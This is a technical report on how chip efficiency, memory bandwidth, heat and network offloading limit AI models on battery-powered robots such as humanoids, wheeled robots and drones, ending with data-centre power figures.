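| Computing's share of total power | Extra running time, chip twice as efficient | Chip four times as efficient | Computing free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 8% | 11% |
| 20% | 11% | 18% | 25% |
| 40% | 25% | 43% | 67% |
| 60% | 43% | 82% | 150% |

Based on published roadmaps, computing hardware could plausibly become about four times as energy-efficient over five years. For a robot that runs for four hours and spends 10% of its power on computing, that would add about 20 minutes of running time. If computing used 60% of the power, it would add more than three hours.

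These gains require the amount of computing to stay the same. A designer who uses the better chip to run a larger model gets no extra running time, though the robot may become more capable.

A faster computer can increase the work a robot does per charge even if it shortens the running time. The energy for a task is the robot's total power multiplied by the time the task takes, and the motors and electronics draw power even while the robot waits for its model's output. Suppose a robot uses 30 W for its computer and 100 W for everything else. Replacing the computer with a 60 W one raises total power from 130 to 160 W. The robot then does more work per charge if it finishes its tasks in less than 81% of the time they took before.

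### Power measurements from humanoids

The Unitree G1 is a Chinese humanoid that many laboratories use. In *Stay Seated*, Yanagida, Miyazawa and Horii (2026) trained one to move around on an office chair. Its battery supplied 111 W when the robot stood still and 101 W when it sat still. At those rates, the 421 Wh battery would last 3.8 and 4.2 hours respectively. Each power figure comes from a single one-minute trial, and the running times assume that the robot can use the battery's full capacity.

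The motors in humanoids like the G1 have to produce torque continuously to hold the body up, which takes current and produces heat even when the robot is still. The chair took much of this load off the legs but saved only 10 W. Most of the remaining 101 W presumably went to the computers, sensors and motor electronics, and to holding up the upper body.

Deniz, Vega and colleagues (2026), in *Identification of a Physics-Based Electrical Power Consumption Model for the Unitree G1*, measured 135 W for a G1 standing at rest, which would drain the same battery in 3.1 hours. Their robot had a robotic hand fitted, and its posture and software may have differed too. Over 897 movements of the left arm, the extra power ranged from −5 W, when the arm ended up in a position that was easier to hold, to 27 W. Such movements therefore add at most a fifth to the resting power, though some movements in a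 separate test drew much more, up to 122 W. In their fitted model, about 10% of the extra power did mechanical work, 42% heated the motor windings and 38% went to friction that rises with speed.

Neither group measured the G1's computer separately. Deniz and colleagues also read a second sensor, on a supply line that they say excludes most of the legs and computers, but it showed 120 W at rest. Taken literally, that would leave only 15 W for the legs and computers together, which is hard to believe. They report that some leg power leaks into this reading.

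*X2-N* (2026) reports more detailed measurements for a 30.7 kg humanoid of the same name that can switch between walking and rolling on wheels. The power figures are battery voltage multiplied by current. Standing used 74 W, which covers the onboard computer, communication modules, motor electronics and other small loads. Walking used 133, 128 and 173 W at nominal speeds of 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 m/s, while rolling with straight knees used 94, 99 and 111 W. The speeds are less reliable than the power figures, because the published energy for 16 metres implies that the robot averaged only about 0.34 m/s in the fastest walking test.

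*ToddlerBot* (2025) gives separate power figures for computing and motion on a small open-source humanoid. The computer and camera use about 15 W, and the designers estimate that the motors use 60 W during continuous walking. The computer and camera thus account for 20% of the total, and the robot could walk 25% longer on a charge if they used no power.

The share is much higher in everyday use. The designers report that a battery lasts three to five hours in research, where the robot walks only occasionally. The robot's larger battery holds about 74 Wh, which implies an average of 15 to 25 W, barely more than the computer and camera use alone. This estimate assumes the larger battery because the smaller one, at about 30 Wh, would imply less power than the computer needs. Computing would therefore use 60% or more of the energy, unless the computer also draws less when the robot is idle.

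| Robot | Battery | Standing | Moving | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 (Yanagida and colleagues) | 421 Wh | 111 W | – | within the 111 W |
| Unitree G1 (Deniz and colleagues) | – | 135 W | up to 27 W more for most arm movements | within the 135 W |
| X2-N | – | 74 W | 128–173 W walking, 94–111 W rolling | within the 74 W |
| ToddlerBot | 74 Wh | – | 75 W walking (estimate) | about 15 W with camera |

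### One humanoid standing and walking

These robots carry modest computers. Running a large model on board a humanoid would require something like the 130 W Jetson T5000. The next table adds this module at full power to X2-N's measured loads and assumes a 421 Wh battery, the size of the G1's. The motion term still includes X2-N's own computer, so the table slightly understates the possible gain.

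| | Standing | Rolling (nominal 1.0 m/s) | Walking (nominal 1.0 m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power without the new module | 74 W | 111 W | 173 W |
| Power with it | 204 W | 241 W | 303 W |
| Running time | 2.1 h | 1.7 h | 1.4 h |
| Running time, chip four times as efficient | 4.0 h | 2.9 h | 2.0 h |
| Running time, computing free | 5.7 h | 3.8 h | 2.4 h |
| Largest possible gain | 2.8-fold | 2.2-fold | 1.8-fold |

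A chip that is four times as efficient adds about 40 minutes of battery life when the robot walks and nearly two hours when it stands. All further chip improvements together could add only another 23 minutes of walking. Computing takes its largest share of the battery when the robot stands, but battery life matters least then, because a robot at a workbench can usually be near a charger or a power cable.

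Adding battery capacity is often an easier way to extend a robot's running time than improving its chip. ToddlerBot's larger battery pack weighs 330 grams and stores about 224 Wh per kilogram. At that ratio, doubling X2-N's 421 Wh battery would add 1.9 kg, or 6% of the robot's mass. Running time would nearly double, even if walking power rose in proportion to weight. The larger pack's casing and electronics would add some mass, and the pack would have to fit into the body and would take longer to charge. Even so, a designer who needs an extra hour from a robot this size can probably get it without waiting for new chips.

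### From cars to insect-sized robots

A heavier machine needs more power to move, but it does not need more computing to recognise objects or plan a route. Computing therefore takes a larger share of the energy in smaller machines.

Computing takes a small share of a self-driving car's energy. An electric car that uses 15 kWh per 100 km for driving needs 7.5 kW at 50 km/h. An 840 W computer would use 10% of the total, and replacing it with one that used no power would extend the range by 11%. In city traffic at 20 km/h, with the same driving energy per kilometre, the computer's share would rise to 22%. The 72 W computer that Tesla put into its cars in 2019 would use about 1% at 50 km/h.

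The 840 W figure comes from an estimate for a whole fleet of cars. In *Data Centers on Wheels*, Sudhakar, Sze and Karaman (2023) modelled the emissions from computers in self-driving vehicles. In an example from the US National Science Foundation's summary of their work, the computers in one billion vehicles, each drawing 840 W for an hour a day, would use about 307 TWh a year and cause roughly the same emissions as all the world's data centres did at the time. Sudhakar and colleagues calculate that if about 95% of vehicles become autonomous, on current trends each computer must draw less than 1.2 kW to keep the fleet's computing emissions below those of data centres. Efficient chips would therefore matter for emissions even though they hardly change how far one car can drive.

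Computing can use most of the energy in wheeled robots that work indoors, because rolling slowly on a flat floor takes little. *Offload or Overload* (2026) gives 30 W for the sensors and motors of Stretch 3, a wheeled robot with one arm, so a Jetson AGX Orin computer at its rated 60 W would use two-thirds of the total power.

Drones need far more power for their weight, because a hovering drone must push air downwards all the time. The least power this takes in theory is

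P = √(T³ ÷ 2ρA)

where T is the drone's weight in newtons, ρ the density of air (1.2 kg per cubic metre) and A the total area its propellers sweep. A 1 kg drone with four 25 cm propellers needs at least 45 W. Real drones need perhaps twice as much, because propellers and motors lose energy.

If a designer shrinks every dimension equally, weight falls with the cube of the length and propeller area with the square. The minimum power then falls as mass to the power 7/6, slightly faster than the mass itself:

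| Mass | Least power to hover |
|---|---|
| 1 kg | 45 W |
| 30 g | 0.75 W |
| 0.1 g, about the size of an insect | 0.001 W |

ToddlerBot's computer and camera use 15 W, which would add a third to the minimum power of the 1 kg drone. That is 20 times the minimum power of the 30 g drone, which could not lift them or their battery. Designers of very small drones therefore build special chips such as Navion, which uses 2 milliwatts to track a drone's position from camera images and motion sensors. Navion would use less than 1% of the 30 g drone's power, but twice the theoretical minimum for the 0.1 g machine to hover. Real insect-sized flyers need much more than this minimum because their wings and motors lose energy, but computing would still take about the same order of power as flight, so they can navigate on their own only if their computing hardware is efficient enough.

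### Conflicting accounts of the computing load

*Humanoid Factors* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) names motors and GPUs as the main loads on a humanoid's battery and describes a three-way trade-off between energy, computing and heat. A larger model needs a faster GPU, which drains the battery sooner and needs more cooling, and the fans and pumps draw power too. A larger battery adds weight for the motors to carry. The paper gives no figures in watts for any of these loads, so it does not show which one limits a robot first.

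They also argue that humanoids, unlike wheeled robots, spend energy on balance and posture even when idle. The G1 test suggests this energy use can be small, since the robot drew only 9% less power sitting than standing, but a single trial on one robot is weak evidence.

*Energy Efficiency in Robotics Software* (2025), a review of research from 2020 to 2024, finds that 54 of 79 studies identify motors and actuators as the major energy consumer. Computing comes second, with 11 studies. These counts don't measure the share of a robot's energy that goes to computing, and most of the studies predate the use of large models on robots.

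Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *CREATE*, put computing's share much higher. They state that in several popular configurations computing uses at least as much energy as the mechanical parts. They cite a paper that found a share above 50% on a four-legged robot, and another in which a language model used most of the energy in a set-up with an NVIDIA GPU and a Franka robot arm. A Franka arm is normally bolted down and plugged into the mains, so the second example is weak evidence about battery-powered robots.

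CREATE itself is a method for running a robot's chip at a lower voltage. This saves energy but also slows the signals, and some arrive too late and cause wrong bits. Xie and colleagues deal with these errors in three ways:

- A circuit detects implausibly large results and clears them.
- A mathematical rotation of the weights spreads out the extreme values that make the robot's planner, a language model, sensitive to errors.
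- A small network predicts how uncertain the controller's next action is, and the chip adjusts its voltage accordingly every few steps. The controller is a smaller network that turns the plan into movements.

The main tests of the method used an AI agent that plays Minecraft. At 0.75 V instead of the usual 0.9 V, the unprotected agent failed almost every task. Clearing the errors restored 71% of its normal success rate on average, and adding the rotation raised this to 97%. A failing agent takes more steps, so cutting the voltage without protection can raise the energy per task.

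At the lowest voltages that preserved the success rate, the energy for arithmetic fell by 40.6% on average. Memory kept its normal voltage, so energy use for the whole chip fell by only 29.5% to 37.3%. Xie and colleagues estimate that this would extend battery life by 15% to 30%.

This estimate implies a particular computing share. If chips use a share c of the robot's power and save a fraction s of it, the total falls to 1 − sc and the running time rises by a gain g:

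1 + g = 1 ÷ (1 − sc), which gives c = g ÷ ((1 + g) × s)

If a 30% saving produces a 15% gain, computing's share of the robot's energy is 0.15 ÷ (1.15 × 0.30) = 43%. If a 35% saving produces a 30% gain, the share is 66%. Pairing the small gain with the large saving gives 37%, and pairing the large gain with the small saving gives 77%.

| Robot and activity | Computing share |
|---|---|
| Implied by Xie and colleagues | 43–66% |
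| ToddlerBot, walking | 20% |
| ToddlerBot, mostly standing | 60% or more |
| X2-N as built, walking at a nominal 1.0 m/s | at most 43% |
| X2-N with a T5000 at 130 W, walking | at least 43% |
| G1 with a T5000 at 130 W, standing | at least 54% |
| Car with an 840 W computer, 50 km/h | 10% |

For X2-N as built, computing's true share must be below 43%, because that figure counts the whole standing load as computing, and the load also powers the motor electronics and other parts. Xie and colleagues' estimate therefore fits a robot that carries a powerful computer and moves slowly or stands still, but it is too high for a small humanoid that walks continuously. On ToddlerBot, cutting the chip's power use by 35% would reduce walking power by 7% and add about five minutes to a one-hour walk.

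The savings are also uncertain because they come from simulations of a chip that Xie and colleagues designed, not from measurements on a robot. Their published time for a planner call, 11.2 milliseconds, looks wrong. The call takes 5.3 trillion multiply-and-add operations, which would need at least 37 milliseconds at the chip's stated peak of 144 trillion operations per second. The controller's figures are consistent. The saving would also shrink for a model that writes long answers, since most of such a model's energy goes to memory.

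### Heat as a separate limit

A battery limits the total energy a robot can use before recharging, while heat limits how much power it can use at any moment. A larger battery, a quick battery swap or a power cable gives the robot more energy but doesn't help it shed heat, so it can still overheat.

Almost all the electricity a computer draws turns into heat. To remove 130 W with air that warms by 15°C on its way through the robot, fans must move

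130 ÷ (1.2 × 1,005 × 15) = 0.0072 cubic metres per second

or about 7 litres, where 1.2 is the density of air in kilograms per cubic metre and 1,005 the heat in joules that warms a kilogram of it by one degree. This is easy to arrange in an open frame. It is harder in a robot that needs protection from dust and splashes, and Liu and colleagues recommend the level of protection found on industrial tools.

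If the shell is sealed, the heat has to leave through the robot's surface, which loses roughly 10 W per square metre for each degree it is warmer than the room. A humanoid with a square metre of surface could thus lose about 150 W with a shell 15°C warmer than the room. X2-N with a T5000 would produce 204 W when standing and about 300 W when walking, because the work its motors do on a level floor also ends up as heat. Its shell would have to be 20 to 30°C warmer than the room, and at the upper end it would be uncomfortable or unsafe to touch. Soft padding, which protects people and the robot in a collision, would make the heat harder to remove.

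Coolers remove less heat in hot surroundings, because heat flow is proportional to the temperature difference between the chip and the air. If a cooler can remove 130 W from a chip at 80°C in a 25°C room, it can remove only about 83 W in a 45°C room. At its rated 8 trillion FP4 operations per joule, the T5000 would then have to slow from 1,035 to about 660 TFLOP/s. A chip with twice the efficiency could do twice as many operations per second within the same heat limit, which applies even when the robot is plugged in.

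Short bursts of computing are easier to cool. Half a kilogram of aluminium absorbs about 18,000 joules as it warms by 40°C, so it can take in 130 W of heat for more than two minutes with no other cooling. A robot that plans for a few seconds and then moves for a minute can therefore use a faster chip than one that runs its model continuously.

Heat also limits the motors. In tests of X2-N, a robot that switches between walking and rolling, 3 of 30 changes from wheels to feet failed under the full weight of the body. The causes included overheated joints, loose screws, operating errors and low battery power. Poor cooling reduced the torque that the ankle motors could produce. Copper's resistance rises by about 20% when it warms by 50°C, so a hot motor produces more heat for the same torque. The motors and computer often share one enclosure, and heat from the chip then reduces the work the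 motors can do before they must stop to cool.

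## Experiments on running robot models onboard and over a network

If a robot cannot carry enough computing hardware, its models can run over a network instead. *Offload or Overload*, a 2026 study by Pohland, Foukas and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, and Microsoft, compared the two arrangements on real robots. Better performance per watt raised the success rate of a model controlling two robot arms from 30% on a Jetson Orin AGX to 80% on a Jetson Thor, which drew only slightly more power.

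### Five workloads on robot computers

The researchers used three robots. Stretch 3 is a $25,000 wheeled machine with one arm and a 216 Wh battery. TurtleBot 4 costs about $2,000 and has wheels and cameras but no arm. The SO-101 is a $300 arm, and they used a stationary pair of them. They ran the robots' software on three NVIDIA boards: the Orin Nano with 8 GB of memory, the Orin AGX with 32 GB and the Thor with 128 GB. For comparison, they ran the same software on an A100 GPU in a data centre, over a connection with a round-trip delay below 15 milliseconds. They repeated each task 20 times.

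| Workload | A100 | Thor | Orin AGX | Limit reached first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLMaps: building a labelled 3D map from 30 seconds of video | reference time | 1.6 times as long | 4.8 times as long | Speed |
| GraphEQA: exploring a room to answer a question, such as whether a door is open | 312 s | 360 s | 511 s | Speed |
| nvblox: driving round a corner past an unexpected obstacle | 100% success | 100% | 100% | None on these three |
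| π0.5: passing a roll of tape between two arms and putting it in a box | 80% success | 80% | 30% | Speed, on the Orin |
| DreamZero: predicting video and actions for grabbing a pan (simulation) | 6.22 s per call | 19.27 s per call | does not fit | Memory size on the Orin, speed on the others |

A robot that has to do all of this needs to keep the models in memory at the same time. Without DreamZero, the models and the operating system take up about 50 GB, which is too much for the 32 GB Orin. Swapping models in and out would take many seconds each time. This limit has little to do with energy efficiency, because the Orin AGX also comes with 64 GB.

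The navigation task shows that average speed can be misleading. The software updated its map of obstacles about as fast on average on the small Orin Nano as on the larger boards, but its slowest updates on the Nano took up to half a second. The TurtleBot detected the obstacle too late in some runs, and its success rate fell to 70%.

### How delay makes a robot fail

π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Each call to the model produces a chunk of 50 future actions. The arms carry out about 20 of them before switching to a newer chunk. A call took about 60 ms on the A100, 144 ms on the Thor and 440 ms on the Orin AGX.

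During a slow call, the arms can run out of actions before the next chunk arrives, so they stop and start again. If the arms follow 30 commands a second, the rate of their cameras, they use 13 actions during a 440 ms call and 4 during a 144 ms call. The new actions are also based on an older image when the call is slow. An arm moving at 10 cm per second travels 4.4 cm during the longer call and 1.4 cm during the shorter one.

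Pohland and colleagues saw jerky movement on the Orin. Most failures came when an arm picked up the tape or handed it over, where an error of a few centimetres is enough to miss or drop it. The drop from 16 successes in 20 attempts to 6 is unlikely to be luck, since chance alone would produce such a gap in about 0.4% of comparisons. The A100 was 2.4 times as fast as the Thor but did no better. For this task, a robot needs a call time somewhere below 440 ms and gains nothing measurable below 144 ms.

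Performance per watt was therefore the limit on the Orin, since the newer Thor made the task feasible at almost the same power. Faster memory explains only part of the improvement, because the Thor's calls were three times as fast, while its rated memory bandwidth is 1.7 times what Prashanthi and colleagues measured on an Orin AGX.

How much delay a robot can tolerate depends on how fast it moves. Jung, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond LLM Serving*, tested this in 43,200 simulated task attempts with four models on an Orin, a Thor and an RTX 4090 desktop GPU. In their system, the robot requests its next chunk while still carrying out the current one, and the "overlap" is the share of the chunk that remains at that moment. The time per action has to satisfy

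time per action ≥ call time ÷ actions remaining

GR00T N1.6, NVIDIA's robot model, produces 16 actions per chunk. On the Thor, its slowest calls took about 127 ms, and the researchers allowed 1.5 times that, 190 ms. At 10% overlap, two actions remain when the next call starts, so each must last 95 ms. At 50% overlap, eight remain and each can last 24 ms. In both cases the new actions begin 190 ms after the camera image, but at 50% the robot has made eight moves since then instead of two.

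The faster setting cut GR00T's time on long tasks by almost two-thirds. On the desktop GPU, it also lowered the success rates of GR00T and a video-based model, Cosmos-Policy, by 31 to 49 percentage points, and those of π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT by 15 to 20. A chip that halved the call time would let the robot move twice as fast with the same overlap and the same number of moves between image and action. So faster hardware can speed up a robot even on tasks that a slow robot already completes. The simulations leave out network delays and physical disturbances, so success rates could fall further on real robots.

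### Battery life with and without an onboard GPU

Pohland and colleagues measured the power of each board with a smart plug. They then estimated how much longer Stretch 3 would run if it carried only a Raspberry Pi 5, a small computer that draws about 6 W, to relay data to a computer elsewhere. The robot's sensors and motors draw 30 W, so the running time would be

216 Wh ÷ (30 W + 6 W) = 6 hours

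The reported gain in running time is up to 160%, so the robot with an onboard GPU runs for 6 ÷ 2.6 = 2.3 hours. That implies a total power draw of 94 W, of which the GPU board uses about 64 W.

| Computer on Stretch 3 | Power | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| GPU board | 64 W | 2.3 h |
| GPU board, twice as efficient | 32 W | 3.5 h |
| GPU board, four times as efficient | 16 W | 4.7 h |
| Relay to a remote computer | 6 W | 6.0 h |

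An onboard computer would have to become almost 11 times as efficient to match the relay. That would take seven years at Epoch AI's trend of 40% a year. Energy limits a wheeled robot that must work a long shift away from a charger.

However, 64 W is the top of the range, presumably for VLMaps, which drew the most power because it processes video continuously. A robot that builds its map once and then works in a familiar room would lose less running time.

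### DreamZero and the nine-year gap

DreamZero is a world-action model, which predicts future video of the scene together with the robot's actions. It needs to finish a call in under a second, and 19.27 seconds on the Thor is 19 times too long. If the Thor's power stayed fixed and its speed rose 40% a year, closing the gap would take

ln 19.27 ÷ ln 1.4 = 8.8 years

If memory bandwidth limited the model and grew at the 19% a year of NVIDIA's data-centre chips, closing the gap would take 17 years.

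The 19.27 seconds may not be a reliable measure of the hardware. Pohland and colleagues also write that only server-grade GPUs can host DreamZero and that the onboard boards they studied didn't support it, so they left it out of their power measurements. The Thor result may therefore come from software that nobody had tuned for the board. The model also occupied more than 120 GB, nearly all of the Thor's memory.

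Software has closed gaps of this size before. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) reports that changes to the DreamZero system, its implementation and the model made it 38 times as fast, bringing it to seven calls a second on server hardware. Hardware improving at 40% a year would take almost 11 years to provide the same gain.

Model design matters just as much. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that FastWAM, a world-action model with 6 billion weights, takes 523 ms per call on the Thor. That is 37 times as fast as DreamZero on the same kind of board. FastWAM saves time by processing the current image without generating the video that would follow.

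Leaving out video prediction may make a model perform worse. *Long-WAM* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a world-action model that keeps video prediction and still runs on the Thor, after 4-bit numbers and tuned software made it 3.2 to 4.1 times as fast on the devices tested. A call takes 107 ms on an RTX 5090 desktop GPU. Controlling a Unitree G1 humanoid, the model stacked moving cups in 95% of trials, while FastWAM and π0.5 failed in all 20. But the models also differ in other ways, including how much video history they receive. DreamZero was limited mainly by the size of its model and the state of its software, and a better chip would have been the slowest way to remove those limits.

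### Why memory bandwidth sets the pace

Xu and colleagues timed 18 open robot models on the Thor. A call took between 77 ms and 6.3 seconds, and the number of weights explained only 9% of the variation. GR00T N1.7 has 3.1 billion weights and VLA-0 has 3.8 billion, but VLA-0 is 53 times slower because it generates its actions as text, one token at a time for 208 tokens. Ten of the 19 configurations were fast enough for LIBERO, a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks that runs at 20 actions a second.

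Most of the faster models write no tokens. They start from a chunk of random numbers and refine it over several passes through a small network, called the action expert. Each pass reads all the weights of that network but uses them on only a few dozen tokens at most, so the chip does little arithmetic for each byte it reads. A worked example from the fastest version of π0.5 shows the effect. One pass reads 322 MB of weights and performs 7.1 billion operations. On the Thor, in FP8:

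reading the weights: 322 MB ÷ 273 GB/s = 1.18 ms

arithmetic: 7.1 × 10^9 ÷ 517 × 10^12 FLOP/s = 0.014 ms

The measured time is 1.92 ms per pass. Doubling the chip's arithmetic speed would save at most 0.007 ms of it.

Several other groups reached the same conclusion. *Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs* (2026) reports that the action expert of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, performs 64.5 FLOP per byte of memory traffic. Keeping the arithmetic units fully busy would take 208 FLOP per byte on the Orin and 945 on the Thor, so a larger share of the newer board's arithmetic capacity goes unused. *Characterizing VLA Models* (Vishwanathan, Subramanian and Raghunathan, 2026) found that action generation, which is limited by memory, took up to 75% of the time for MolmoAct-7B on the two boards.

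A model for docking lunar rovers shows how little a FLOP rating can reveal. In *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026), the calculated minimum time per call is 108 ms on an RTX 5090 and 340 ms on a Thor, although the Thor has the higher rating:

| | RTX 5090 | Thor |
|---|---|---|
| Rated speed, 16-bit | 210 TFLOP/s | 250 TFLOP/s |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,792 GB/s | 273 GB/s |
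| Rated power | 575 W | 130 W |
| Minimum time per call | 108 ms | 340 ms |
| Energy per call at rated power | 62 J | 44 J |

The Thor's rated FLOP per joule is 5.3 times the desktop card's, but its energy per call is only 1.4 times better.

Jung and colleagues tested the balance between compute and memory by slowing parts of the boards. On the Thor, cutting the GPU's clock speed to less than a third made calls take 1.3 to 2.3 times as long. Cutting the memory's clock speed to about a sixth made them take 3.3 to 4.7 times as long and raised the energy per call by 56% to 110%, because the chip kept drawing power while it waited for data. The test somewhat exaggerates the importance of memory, since almost any program becomes memory-bound if the memory is slow enough.

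Slowing the GPU on the older Orin cut the energy per call by 24% to 32% but roughly doubled the time per call. On the Thor, it saved only 1% to 4% of the energy, so it would barely extend battery life there.

*How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026), which calculates speeds from hardware ratings, predicts that memory also limits the image and language stages on the Thor. But Xu and colleagues measured those stages in optimised versions of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 and found them 1.7 to 3.7 times slower than the hardware allows. They attribute most of the difference to software. In the fastest version of GR00T N1.7, preparing images and text on the CPU takes 39% of the call, and a better GPU would not shorten that step.

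### Compressed and smaller models

Xu and colleagues shortened a π0.5 call on the Thor from 318 to 44 ms without changing the chip. Compiling the program into a single block of GPU work made it 2.5 times as fast. Replacing the standard software with FlashRT, which merges many small GPU operations into fewer large ones, made it another 1.8 times as fast, and storing the weights in FP8 and FP4 added a further factor of 1.6. Hardware improving by 40% a year would take almost six years to match the combined 7.2-fold speedup. The 44 ms is also shorter than the 60 ms that Pohland and colleagues measured on the A100, though their version handled three cameras instead of two and produced more actions per call.

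*LoopQ* (Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin, 2026) seems to contradict this. Its 4-bit versions of π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT all ran slower on the Thor than the 16-bit originals, by up to 1.9 times. The results differ because *LoopQ*, like the published methods it tested, compressed the image and language parts of π0.5 but left the action expert in 16 bits. The action expert has only 13% of the weights but takes 63% of the GPU time. On an H100, a π0.5 call would be at most 1.09 times as fast even if the compressed parts took no time. FlashRT also compresses the action expert and has fast routines for the short formats.

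The loss of accuracy depends on how hard the test is. On the standard LIBERO tasks, most of the 4-bit models did as well as the originals. When Bukhari and colleagues changed conditions such as the camera position, lighting and layout of objects, some versions that had seemed to lose nothing lost 1.5 to 4.3 percentage points. Xu and colleagues checked only that the compressed models' actions resembled the originals', so their faster models may also succeed less often.

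Compression reliably saves memory, cutting its use by a factor of two to three in tests by Bukhari and colleagues. This can make the difference between a model running and not running at all. OpenVLA-7B needs about 14 GB in FP16, according to the survey *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026). That may be more than a Jetson Orin NX has left after loading the operating system and camera data.

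*ASENA* (2026) also ran a large model on a humanoid, using a Thor carried by a Unitree G1 for navigation. Each call took 2,806 ms at first. The developers then converted the language model to FP8 and cut its vocabulary from 152,596 entries to 768, because a model that only steers a robot needs few words. This reduced the time per call to 877 ms, which may be fast enough to choose a route but is slow for avoiding a person who steps in the way.

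Small models can run on much cheaper boards. In *Bimanual Manipulation Within an 8 GB Budget* (2026), a compact policy for two arms takes about 18 ms per call on an entry-level Jetson. Such a policy is limited by the range of tasks it can learn rather than by energy, memory or speed, so a more efficient chip would help only by allowing a larger model.

### Energy per call

Robot models differ more in energy per call than in success rate. *Decoupling Vision, Language, and Action for Efficient Multi-Task Robot Policies* (2026) estimates the energy per call on a workstation GPU at 31.7 J for π0.5, 13.7 J for GR00T N1.7 and 2.07 J for DEM, a small model with a similar success rate. DEM saves energy partly by encoding the instruction once and reusing the result, instead of reprocessing it for every image. At one call per second, π0.5 would use about as much power as the Stretch 3 robot's motors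 and sensors, and DEM about a fifteenth as much.

Jung and colleagues measured the energy for whole tasks on the Thor. At the slowest setting, GR00T N1.6 used 16.8 J for a short task that succeeded, and π0.5 used 44.4 J. Stretch 3's motors and sensors use 16.8 J in about half a second. Cosmos-Policy, which generates video, used more than 1,000 J. The figures for the models cover only the supply lines to the processors, not the rest of the board.

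These averages are far below the 64 W for Stretch 3's computer because the chip was idle most of the time. At the slowest setting, π0.5 makes one call every 2.7 seconds and averages at most 2.1 W. A busier robot makes far more calls, and other programs, such as mapping, may run continuously. For a robot that only handles objects, cutting the board's idle power could extend battery life more than raising its FLOP per joule.

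Generating text takes a lot of energy by comparison. *From Single-Shot QA to Continuous Perception* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 12B, a model that answers questions about images, used 943 J to write a 256-token answer on a Jetson board. A 50 Wh battery would cover at most 191 such answers. One answer takes as much energy as Stretch 3's motors and sensors use in 31 seconds, so energy can become the limiting factor for a robot that writes out its reasoning before each movement.

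Some models write out their reasoning. Xu and colleagues report that DeepThinkVLA takes 2,396 ms per call on the Thor with its written reasoning and 142 ms without it. They did not test how many tasks the model completes without the reasoning.

### What offloading costs

Offloading takes most of the computer's power draw off the robot's battery, but the robot then depends on a network. Pohland and colleagues ran π0.5 on a DGX Spark, a desktop AI computer near the robot, and reached 80% success over an ideal connection. With an added delay averaging 10 ms each way and varying by about 15 ms, success fell to 70%. Switching to the faster A100 restored it to 80%. In the navigation task, a similar delay lowered success from 100% to 80%.

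These losses are weaker evidence than the Orin's failures. If the researchers again made 20 attempts, the drop from 80% to 70% is two extra failures, which could easily be chance. The round trip also added only 20 ms on average, while the Thor was 84 ms slower than the A100 without lowering the success rate. If the loss is real, variation in the delay probably matters more than the average, because a single late chunk can leave the arms without actions.

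The pair of arms sent images from three cameras at 640 × 480 pixels and 30 frames a second, which took about 100 Mbit/s even with lossless compression. A few dozen such robots would need several gigabits a second, more than one ordinary wireless network can carry. Lossy compression reduced the pair's stream to 12 or 6.5 Mbit/s but lowered the success rate.

VLMaps gives more detailed figures on that trade-off. At full quality, its map contained 59 kinds of object:

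| Video sent | Network load | Objects still found |
|---|---|---|
| 640 × 480, 15 frames a second | 20.3 Mbit/s | 100% (reference) |
| 640 × 480, 10 frames a second | 13.7 Mbit/s | 91.5% |
| 320 × 240, 15 frames a second | 5.4 Mbit/s | 84.7% |
| 160 × 120, 15 frames a second | 1.7 Mbit/s | 81.4% |
| 640 × 480, 1 frame a second | 1.8 Mbit/s | 71.2% |

At the lowest loads, a blurry video that shows every movement served the map better than a sharp video with few frames.

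Robots that share a network also delay one another. When the researchers replayed the traffic of several robots, each sending 50 Mbit/s over Wi-Fi, the round-trip delay for another robot rose to about 25 ms on average and varied widely. Their Wi-Fi equipment was recent and had no interference from neighbouring networks, so delays could be worse in a busy warehouse.

Several robots can share one chip when their models run over a network. An A100 processed a batch of four π0.5 requests in 158 ms, about as long as a Thor takes for one, so it could replace four onboard Thors. Batching did not help the image-segmentation model in VLMaps, which took four times as long for four requests. Running different programs on one chip is harder. When π0.5 and VLMaps ran on the A100 together with no limit on how much either could use, π0.5's calls took up to 3.3 times as long. Reserving 90% of the chip for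 π0.5 nearly removed the delay, but VLMaps then took 3.6 times as long per frame.

A designer can avoid much of this by splitting the work according to how much delay each part tolerates. Arm control needs a response within 100 to 200 ms, while planning can wait seconds and map updates can sometimes wait minutes. Huang and colleagues tested this split in simulated household tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the planner and their own model as the controller. Together, the two models completed 54.4% of the tasks, compared with 31.4% for the controller alone and 25.2% for the planner alone. The large planner can run in a data centre without draining the robot's battery, and a brief network failure delays the next plan without stopping an arm mid-movement.

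## Power as a limit on data-centre AI

A data centre can run for as long as it has electricity, so it is limited by the power its supply can deliver at any moment. The largest AI sites now need as much power as a big city, and their demand has grown much faster than the efficiency of chips.

### How much power AI data centres need

In November 2026, the largest AI data centre was the New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts it at about 1,037 MW of IT power, which covers the computing hardware but not cooling. Colossus 2, which Elon Musk's SpaceXAI runs in Tennessee, is second, with 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

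Epoch AI adds 20% to these figures for cooling at the largest cloud companies' sites and 40% at others, unless it has better evidence for a site. On those assumptions, Colossus 2 would need about 1,320 MW in total and New Carlisle about 1,240 MW, which reverses their order. The estimates come from satellite images, permits and chip counts, and about 80% of them fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

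The record for a single site has risen quickly:

| Date | Record holder | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 237 MW |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 278 MW |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 398 MW |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 626 MW |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 910 MW |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 946 MW |
| October 2026 | New Carlisle | 1,037 MW |
| May 2028 (planned) | Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW |

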